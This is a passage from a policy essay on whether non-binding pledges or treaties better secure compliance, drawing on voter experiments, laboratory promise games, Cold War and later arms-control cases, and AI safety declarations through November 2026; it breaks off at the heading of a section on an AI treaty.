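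A clear and well-publicized pledge may also attract attention. Casler and colleagues examined about 95,000 short clips of television news about climate change. Clips that mentioned Paris were 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "target," "meet" or "fail." This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a numerical target helps journalists describe a government as succeeding or failing. A pledge can state such a target as clearly as a treaty can.

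Leaders can also defend themselves. When the American government in the shaming experiments apologized and promised to do more, foreign criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 8 points instead of 22. Telling other countries not to meddle helped little. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, argue that governments choose their response to an alleged violation according to what their supporters value, such as lawfulness, morality or loyalty to the nation. A leader who breaks a pledge rather than a treaty can also say that the promise was never legally binding. If voters accept that excuse, the audience cost of breaking a pledge would be lower than these surveys suggest.

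People who disapprove of a leader's policy do not necessarily vote against that leader. In another experiment by Casler and colleagues, 2,013 American adults chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed in party, age, tax policy and nine other respects. Candidates who promised to meet the country's Paris target won 53% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they would not. The gap was 13 points among Democrats, but Republicans slightly preferred candidates who rejected the target.

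Party loyalty limited how many votes candidates lost by rejecting the target. In contests between the two parties, Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67% of the time, and still did so 60% of the time when that candidate rejected the target. A drop of that size could decide a close election. But the candidates also gave reasons for their positions, either averting the worst effects of climate change or keeping energy cheap, so some of the difference reflects those goals rather than the pledge.

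Chilton and Linos doubt that changes in public opinion reliably change policy. Voters may not care enough about an issue for politicians to follow their wishes, and a rise in support from 20% to 30% may not affect a government's decision. A similar rise near 50% could matter more because it might create a majority.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, so it is a poor guide to promises made by governments that do not face competitive elections. Casler and colleagues note some evidence of audience costs in autocracies, particularly among elites, but think these costs may not arise there over climate policy. If a government faces little punishment at home for breaking either a pledge or a treaty, other states need another reason to believe its promises.

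## Laboratory games in which players make promises they may break

In laboratory games, people make promises with real money at stake and then decide whether to keep them, whereas survey respondents judge promises that somebody else has broken. Experimenters can also remove most outside reasons for keeping a promise by making players anonymous and unable to punish each other, so players who still keep their word must have some other reason.

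### Two games about a common fund

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players get €10 each and the experimenter doubles the fund. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with €20. If nobody contributes, each keeps €10. But a player gets back only €0.50 for each euro contributed, so each does best by contributing nothing. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends up with €25 and the others with €15. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

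A threshold game adds a target that the group must reach to avoid a loss. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 40 groups of six students play such a game. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose it.

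A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 per round from every student. In the others it took €4 per round from three "poor" students, leaving them with €28 each, and nothing from three "rich" students, who kept €40 each.

Students in the equal groups had €34 left at that point. If all of them gave €2 in each remaining round, they reached the target and kept €20 each. If nobody gave any more, each had an even chance of keeping or losing the €34, and so would keep €17 on average. The game is a coordination problem, because a player gains nothing by contributing when the others do not, and nothing by holding back €2 if the group then misses its target.

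Half the groups could also make non-binding pledges, after the third and seventh rounds, about how much they intended to give. Among the equal groups, 5 of 10 reached the target without pledges and 7 of 10 with them. Among the unequal groups, 2 of 10 reached it without pledges and 6 of 10 with them. Overall, 7 of 20 groups succeeded without pledges and 13 of 20 with them. If pledges made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about 6% of the time, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

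On average, the groups gave about what they had pledged. Before the last three rounds, the equal groups promised an average of €29.60 and then gave €30.00, while the unequal groups promised €32.60 and gave €31.80. Students whose contributions strayed further from their pledges were more often in groups that failed. But a broken pledge could be a result of failure as well as a cause, since nobody has a reason to keep paying once the target is out of reach.

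### Known and unknown thresholds

Players in a coordination problem have a selfish reason to keep their promises. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, removed that reason in half of their groups and changed little else.

In one experiment, 400 students played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group's contributions fell below a threshold, each member lost about €15. In 20 groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. In the other 20, they knew that a spinning wheel would set it between 100 and 200 after they had contributed. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge.

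If the threshold is known and everyone has promised 15 chips, a player who holds back five of them saves €5 but loses more than €15, because the group falls short. When the threshold is unknown, no single chip is decisive, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Once the group has contributed 100 chips, one more lowers the risk of the loss by a percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment added, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who contributes it and €2 to the group as a whole, but it costs that player €1.

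| What players did not know in advance | Average pledge, in chips | Average contribution, in chips | Players who gave less than they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 2% |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 14.4 | 15.6 | 2% |
| Threshold | 15.8 | 7.7 | 82% |
| Threshold and size of the loss | 15.5 | 8.0 | 75% |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because a single player in each gave far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and 16 of them had contributed too little to meet any possible threshold.

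Players promised slightly more in the game where they broke most of their promises. An observer who judged the groups by the size of their pledges would have trusted the wrong ones, but one who understood the payoffs would not have.

The students contributed about eight chips each when the threshold was unknown, whereas purely selfish players would have given none. It is unclear whether their pledges affected how much they gave, because Barrett and Dannenberg included no groups without pledges.

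Students in Vienna later played a very similar game, without practice rounds and with expensive chips that cost €0.50 instead of €1. They mostly kept their pledges even when the threshold was unknown. They had also played a first round without pledges. Adding pledges raised the average chance of reaching the threshold from 30% to 60% when it was known, and from 37% to 50% when it was not. This fits the idea that pledges help more in a coordination problem, though they also helped somewhat in the dilemma.

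### Peer review and modest promises

Governments often try to strengthen pledges by reviewing them, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each student had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was sure to lose €20 per player, and the risk of that loss then fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips. Above 50, an expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.45 to its giver and €2.25 to the group as a whole, so a player always earned more by keeping the chip, even after pledging to contribute it.

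The students chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 for "very good" to 6 for "insufficient". Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised pledges more clearly than contributions. Contributions were highest when the grading came last. They were then 19% higher than without review, which reduced the average risk of the loss from 84% to 62%. Even that increase in contributions could plausibly be due to chance. In every version, the average contribution was lower than the average pledge.

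The pledges were still informative, mainly when they were low. Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes didn't. When students graded each other at the end, those who had pledged more received worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount.

A few determined free riders could ruin a group. Only one of the 11 most successful groups included a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, whereas the six least successful groups averaged 1.7 such players. Other members saw this and cut their contributions in the second stage. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes a similar division in another experiment, where communication helped cooperative players persevere when the group fell behind but did not sway the real free riders.

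If promises are hard to enforce, players may do better to promise less. *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments* (Dannenberg 2016) compared agreements that required full cooperation with agreements that required only a minimum contribution. When players could not punish each other, the modest agreements worked better because groups were more likely to reach and keep them. Groups also made ambitious agreements at the start, but some players broke them and cooperation collapsed. When players could punish each other, the ambitious agreements worked better and led to very high cooperation. This supports the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep commitments need enforcement.

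*Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) compared binding and non-binding rules directly. In its public goods game, players' commitments could not fall over time, as the Paris Agreement prescribes. Adding a minimum contribution for everyone increased cooperation only if the minimum was binding. This is weaker evidence for treaties than it seems, because players usually cannot break a binding rule in a laboratory, whereas a state can break a treaty. The result shows the value of guaranteed compliance, which a treaty's legal form does not provide.

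### Why people keep promises that cost them money

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studies a game in which selfish players would never keep a promise. Two anonymous players play only once. The first can opt out, in which case each gets $5. If the first opts in, the second can either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or cooperate and take $10, which gives the first a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who gets nothing can't tell whether the second chose not to cooperate or the result was bad luck.

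In some sessions, the second player could first send a handwritten message. Across these sessions and others in which opting out paid each player $7, 34% of second players cooperated when they couldn't send messages and 57% did when they could. Of those who promised to cooperate, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

Part of the gap between 79% and 33% is probably screening, since players who already meant to cooperate had more reason to say so. But screening alone would have left the overall rate at 34%. It rose to 57%, so the messages must have changed what some players did. First players also believed the promises, opting in 79% of the time after a promise and 37% of the time otherwise.

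Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect of promises to guilt. A promise raises the other player's expectations, and people dislike letting others down. Consistent with this, second players who cooperated thought that first players expected more of them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested this explanation experimentally and found that changed expectations could not account for the effect. People seem to prefer keeping their word for its own sake. Concern about being watched is a less likely explanation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the original experiment with a double-blind procedure that concealed players' choices produced statistically indistinguishable results.

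The wording of a promise matters too. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players who could send only a ready-made promise or nothing behaved much as players did when no messages were allowed. A summit declaration that many governments sign may resemble that ready-made promise more than a personal message, but so may a treaty.

### Where promises help

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation in games where players gain by cheating. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, which would put the typical player who could communicate above about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages.

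Much of the increase in cooperation from meeting in person may have little to do with promises. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74% of this increase to players recognizing which partners were cooperative and acting accordingly, so promises could account for at most about 15 points.

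Whether promises help depends on the form of communication as well as on whether players gain by cheating. Agranov's *Communication in Games*, a survey of many experiments, finds that free conversation helps a lot in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, but bare statements of intended actions have little or no effect. Such statements can be enough in a coordination problem, particularly if both players gain equally from the best outcome.

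Non-binding promises work less well when the players disagree about which outcome is best. In one game of this kind, players coordinated 48% of the time without messages. The rate rose to 95% when one player could announce an intended action, but only to 55% when both could, presumably because each announced the outcome they preferred. Two governments that both want a common standard may have the same difficulty if each pledges to follow its own.

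The pattern therefore holds best for bare pledges, such as numerical targets. It also comes mostly from comparing experiments that had different rules and players. In the main experiments on pledges, only Tavoni and colleagues compared groups with and without pledges, and they studied only a coordination problem.

### From students to governments

The temptations in these games were small. A player who broke a promise to cooperate in the trust game gained $4. Guilt may easily outweigh that, but it is much less likely to outweigh a decisive military or commercial advantage. Players in the threshold and review experiments also saw exactly what everyone had contributed, while governments often have to guess.

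The players in all three experiments were students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, and none of the experiments described here used diplomats or officials. Results can differ outside universities. Dannenberg and Martinsson ran public goods experiments with members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal. Non-binding agreements had only a weak effect on cooperation, even though the members had long depended on one another and might be expected to take promises more seriously.

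In laboratory games, the person who makes a promise also decides whether to keep it, whereas a government may inherit a promise from its predecessor. If people mainly dislike breaking their own word, as Vanberg's results suggest, a new leader will have less reason to keep an inherited promise. A new leader could be somewhat more likely to feel guilt about disappointing others, because foreign governments would still expect compliance.

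Leaders also answer to voters. *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, by Hamman, Weber and Woon, describes a public goods game in which groups elected one member to decide how much everyone contributed. The groups usually chose leaders who made everyone contribute fully, and replaced those who did not. But a national leader decides for only one of the countries that share the benefits of an international agreement, so voters may prefer someone who relies on other countries to contribute.

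In other ways, the games probably underestimate how often governments keep non-binding pledges. The partners in the trust game never dealt with each other again, and cheating did not harm a player's reputation. Governments have reputations to protect and expect to deal with each other for decades.

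## Agreements that were tested: arms control and security cases

Some non-binding pledges on arms control and security have done well, and some treaties have failed. The pledges' success may be surprising, because a government that cheats on an arms agreement may gain a military advantage over a rival. Judging whether legal form mattered in any of these cases requires guessing what would have happened under the other form. The guess is easier when a state made much the same promise in both forms, as several of these states did.

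### Limits without a treaty in force

SALT II became about as weak as a written pledge can be. Guzman and Meyer think that the Reagan administration's refusal to seek ratification cancelled any legal obligation from Carter's signature. They consider it debatable whether the remaining commitment was soft law or purely political. Both superpowers were building new missiles and had reason to exceed the limits. Even so, in 1985 the US Navy took an older missile submarine out of service so that a new one would not put the country over the limits.

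The two countries followed the treaty's limits more closely than its required reductions. If the treaty had been ratified, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 older missiles and bombers by the end of 1981, but it never scrapped them. Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of testing a new missile that the treaty prohibited and of encrypting its test data. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer follow the limits, and that November it exceeded one of them by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles.

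Exceeding the SALT II limits did the United States little harm. Moscow protested but said it would stay within the limits for the time being, and a year later the two governments signed a much stricter treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Ratification would probably not have made the limits last longer, because SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, eleven months before the United States exceeded them.

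The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 had even less legal structure. In September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides signed no text, agreed on no numbers and arranged no inspections, yet both took thousands of warheads out of service.

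At first neither side had much reason to cheat, since both feared that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its weapons. Russia's incentive to cheat grew as its army weakened and small nuclear weapons became more useful to it. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia never finished its part, but Russia has faced no obvious consequences. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads. The US government's own estimate has for several years been 1,000 to 2,000, a range too wide to show how far Russia kept its word.

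Bush could not have achieved this quickly by treaty. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union was three months from dissolution. A later treaty might have kept more pressure on Russia, though mostly by adding numerical limits and inspections. Russia's superiority in tactical weapons remains a problem for the United States. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called it an "intolerable disadvantage", according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

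### The Helsinki Final Act

Dissidents and foreign governments can use a pledge against the government that made it. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which, under its own terms, could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. The Soviet government wanted the other signatories to accept Europe's postwar borders, and in return it agreed to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and conscience. It had a strong reason to break that promise, because free criticism threatened one-party rule.

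The Soviet Union broke the human rights commitments it made in the Helsinki Final Act. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document Soviet violations. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp and five in exile, and by 1982 arrests had forced the group to disband. But similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, and Western governments raised the cases of individual prisoners at the Final Act's follow-up meetings. The political scientist Daniel Thomas has argued that this pressure helped to end communist rule. How much it contributed is hard to say, since the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev wanted reforms anyway.

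The Soviet Union had also ratified a binding treaty with similar human rights provisions, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1973. The covenant came into force in March 1976, two months before Orlov founded his group, but the Soviet authorities still sent him to a labor camp. Charter 77, the Czechoslovak dissident movement, invoked both the covenant and the Helsinki Final Act.

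If anything, the non-binding Helsinki pledge gave outsiders more leverage than the human rights covenant did. States reported on the covenant to a committee of experts, whereas the Helsinki meetings also dealt with trade and security, so Western governments could withhold something Moscow wanted. That advantage came from the follow-up process, which negotiators could have attached to a treaty too. It is unclear whether Moscow would have signed such a treaty, since it may have accepted the human rights language partly because it expected a non-binding text to be harmless.

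### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration did not submit it as a treaty to the Senate, where it would have failed. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the deal, so at most 42 supported it. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator votes.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. He thought the terms too generous, and he could put heavy pressure on Iran by restoring American sanctions, since many foreign companies would give up trade with Iran to keep their access to the US financial system. Because the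 deal was non-binding, he did not have to give notice or claim that Iran had committed a material breach.

Treaty form alone would probably have delayed Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal by some months. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 on six months' notice, without a Senate vote. The support needed for ratification might have mattered more than the legal status, because Trump would have found it harder to abandon a deal that many Republican senators had voted for. But those senators would have demanded different terms, which Iran might have refused, so the realistic alternative to the non-binding pledge in 2015 was no deal.

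Leaving the deal hurt the United States in some ways. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, though the deal allowed only 3.67%. In 2020, when the United States tried to use the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, 13 of the 15 members of the Security Council objected, mostly on the ground that it had left the deal. When talks on reviving the deal began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that a future president would not leave again, and the Biden administration said it could not give one. Iran plainly trusted American promises less, but it was reacting to what Trump had done and might have reacted in much the same way if he had left a treaty.

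Iran did have one binding treaty with the United States, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, and used it to sue over the renewed sanctions at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to let through humanitarian goods and parts needed for the safety of civilian aircraft. The Trump administration announced the same day that it was terminating the treaty. Because the treaty was binding, Iran got a hearing and a court order, but it still did not get the trade it had been promised.

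### The Budapest Memorandum

In December 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, though Moscow controlled their launch codes. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

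Lawyers disagree about whether the Budapest Memorandum is a treaty. It took effect on signature, some of its wording resembles that of a binding text, and Ukraine registered it with the UN in 2014. But much of it reaffirms promises the signatories had made elsewhere. The American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine, and the US government has since called the commitments political.

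The dispute matters less than it seems, because Russia had also made the central promise in treaties. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state's territory, and Russia and Ukraine agreed to respect each other's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it broke the memorandum and both treaties. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing binding, but that argument would apply equally to treaties and non-binding pledges.

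Russia came under sanctions and lost its place in the Group of Eight after it annexed Crimea, and it came under far heavier sanctions after its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments were reacting to the seizure of territory, and they would probably have done just as much without the Budapest Memorandum. A clearly binding memorandum would hardly have stopped a government that was prepared to accept these penalties.

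The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and making the same words legally binding would not have added that obligation. A deeper commitment might have deterred Russia, but the United States was unwilling to promise a military defense, whether binding or not. Ukrainian leaders have since asked for legally binding guarantees, but they most need their partners to promise more than the memorandum did.

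### Two broken treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the states that keep the original texts. It ran a secret germ weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, and expanded it after signing the convention. The convention had no inspectors, so the chance of getting caught was small, and Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

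In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The United States said it suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could not prove one, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action by the Security Council. Even after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, the British and American governments pressed Moscow mostly in private, partly to protect other negotiations. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The Soviet Union had faced few consequences for breaking a binding treaty for almost two decades.

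In the United States, by contrast, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in a unilateral statement in 1969, before any treaty existed. The government destroyed its stocks within about four years, although the CIA kept a small cache of toxins in defiance of his order. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the pledge was easy to keep. Each superpower's behavior followed its view of the weapon more closely than the form of its promise. Inspections would have had a better chance than legal force of changing Soviet behavior, although Moscow might not have joined a convention that included them.

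The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a harder case because it worked for years. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each inspected the other's sites until 2001. Russia later wanted such missiles again, partly because neighbors such as China were free to build them. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing one, the 9M729. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Kremlin denied this, and that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed earlier reports of Russia firing the missile there.

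The United States first responded with diplomacy and sanctions on two Russian companies. In August 2019 it withdrew from the treaty, which freed both countries to build the missiles the treaty had banned. That was a modest penalty for Russia and may even have suited it. Withdrawal also suited American officials who wanted missiles to counter China's, so the United States may have left as much for that reason as because of the breach.

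After the treaty ended, Russia pledged not to deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729, and Russia withdrew the pledge in August 2025. A pledge in place of the original treaty would surely have been worse in one respect, because the two governments would have been less likely to let foreign inspectors into their missile plants for 13 years. But those inspections had ended by the time of the alleged violation, and only the legal obligation remained.

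### New START's limits after the treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. It expired on February 5, 2026, after barely functioning for three years. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, recounts that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own. American officials found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits, but thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024.

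The two governments had used the treaty's only extension in 2021 and had not started work on a replacement, so by 2025 a pledge was the only quick way to keep the limits. In September, Putin proposed that both sides observe them for another year, without verification. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but by January he was saying "if it expires, it expires", as quoted by the nonprofit NTI. Officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, but the treaty lapsed without an American reply to Putin's proposal, and Trump called for a better treaty.

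American officials objected mainly to the content of the old limits, which did not bind China or cover Russia's tactical weapons. They also cited Russia's record of compliance. Trump said the treaty was "being grossly violated", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in remarks quoted by the think tank NIPP (2026), said Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023 after flouting its terms for years. If they meant this, Russia's breach of a treaty had made its next promise less valuable, as the reputation theory predicts, but a government that wanted to be free of the limits would have said the same.

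Both countries could exceed the old limits by loading warheads from storage. The figures for land-based missiles and submarines are what the Federation considers possible or realistic, and those for bombers are the number of weapons available to load.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
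| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Probably years |

Russia's foreign ministry at first declared that the country was no longer bound. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia's moratorium remained in effect, but only while the United States stayed within the limits (The Moscow Times, 2026). Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has remained below the limits, but they estimate that its missiles carry roughly 1,600 warheads, so close to the old limit that outsiders could easily miss a small breach. Putin is to reconsider the moratorium in 2027.

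The United States has made no matching promise. In February, DiNanno pointed out that it had unused nuclear capacity the president could use. Days after the expiry, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, which would not necessarily take the country over the old totals. Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador in Geneva said in July that Washington was not yet talking of more warheads, but was ready to use its reserve capacity and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

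Talks on a replacement have hardly moved. On November 19 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, and the five recognized nuclear powers had endorsed the same formula on nuclear war in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). On December 5 Lavrov doubted that returning to the old agreements would be useful, and said Russia had to take account of British and French weapons too (Kommersant, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным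 договорённостям с США*, 2026).

New START's expiry in February 2026 comes closer than the other cases to isolating the effect of a legal obligation. The limits Russia promised to observe stayed the same, and there was no verification before or after. Only the legal obligation ended, and Russia's forces do not seem to have grown as a result.

That is some evidence for the realists, but ten months is a short time for weapons that take years to reload. Russia may have regarded the limits as voluntary since 2023. It also has practical reasons for restraint, since both countries planned their new weapons around the treaty's limits and Russia's program is running late. Both sides know that an American buildup would give Russia reason to respond. Fear of the other side's response can sustain a limit whether or not it is law, as it apparently did with SALT II.

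### What famous cases leave out

These agreements are a poor sample because people remember them for the dramatic things that happened to them. In a hypothetical example, states make 1,000 treaties and 1,000 non-binding pledges, and break 50 of the treaties and 150 of the pledges. If historians write about 40% of the broken treaties but only 10% of the broken pledges, readers will know of 20 failed treaties and 15 failed pledges. Treaties will look less reliable, although states broke pledges three times as often.

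Kept promises attract even less attention. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials fear that Russia may be preparing to put one there, which Kristensen and colleagues say would be unprecedented. Almost sixty years of compliance rarely feature in arguments about whether treaties work, though they may not prove much, since states had few uses for such a weapon for most of that time.

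These cases also involve mostly great powers and vital interests, where the extra penalty for breaking a treaty is most likely to be too small to matter. Russia's disregard for its treaties with Ukraine is weak evidence of whether a government would break a binding rule on fisheries or banking.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the agreements that were never made. If non-binding promises are less credible, some governments will refuse to rely on them, and historians will have no breach to study. Iran's 2021 request for a guarantee became public only because there was already a deal to revive.

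## What AI declarations and treaties have led to so far

No AI agreement has yet faced a test like the ones that ended SALT II and the Iran deal. The Bletchley Declaration is only three years old, and most later texts commit governments to too little for anyone to prove a breach. Still, governments have kept some of their AI promises and dropped others, and the first treaty efforts also have a short record.

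### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Along with many general resolutions, the signatories agreed to support scientific research on the risks of the most capable models and to meet again in 2024. A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim report on AI risks in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories kept both promises, but these were easy to keep because neither limited what a government or company could do with AI.

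In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union set a harder goal, which was to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit. These thresholds are levels of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. China did not sign. The statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds. The governments let the goal lapse, and none of them seems to have suffered for it.

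Sixteen AI companies separately promised in Seoul that each would publish its own framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit, and four more joined later. About 12 of the 20 had done so around the deadline. Their task was easier than the governments' because each company could publish without the others, and some of the leading companies already had a framework.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement in Paris, which dealt more with access to AI and its energy use than with severe risks. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. If signing had no consequences, both governments could have signed the statement and ignored it, so they must have expected that critics would hold a signature against them or that a refusal would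 please someone.

The United States and China both joined the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and international organizations adopted in February 2026. The philosopher Luciano Floridi notes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that the declaration emphasizes inclusive and human-centered AI but gives nobody a specific responsibility.

The two countries had also made a much narrower promise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already committed to this in 2022, but China had not. Neither government has an obvious reason to break the promise, because a leader who hands the launch decision to software gives up power and risks an accidental war. A government might still be tempted if it feared a surprise attack that would kill its leaders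 before they could respond. Outsiders cannot tell whether either country is keeping the promise, because they cannot inspect its command systems. A treaty would have the same weakness unless it came with inspections, which neither government is likely to accept.

| Text | Who joined | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
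| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | 2 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No |

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

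The newest text has far fewer signatories but much more content. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it on November 9, together with the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

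The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) commits policy makers to offering confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Both groups promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

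Other passages are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signatories only recognize the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. None of the promises has a deadline, but some are specific enough for an outsider to check. In a year or two, for example, it should be fairly easy to find out whether all nine governments have a whistleblower channel.

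The absence of the United States and China matters a great deal because most of the leading developers are in those two countries, and only their home governments can fully regulate them. Making the commitments non-binding partly made up for this. Companies cannot join a treaty between states, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI could make non-binding promises that the American government had not made. If the signatories had insisted on a treaty, they would have lost these promises, and the United States probably still would not have joined.

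### A treaty that is not yet in force

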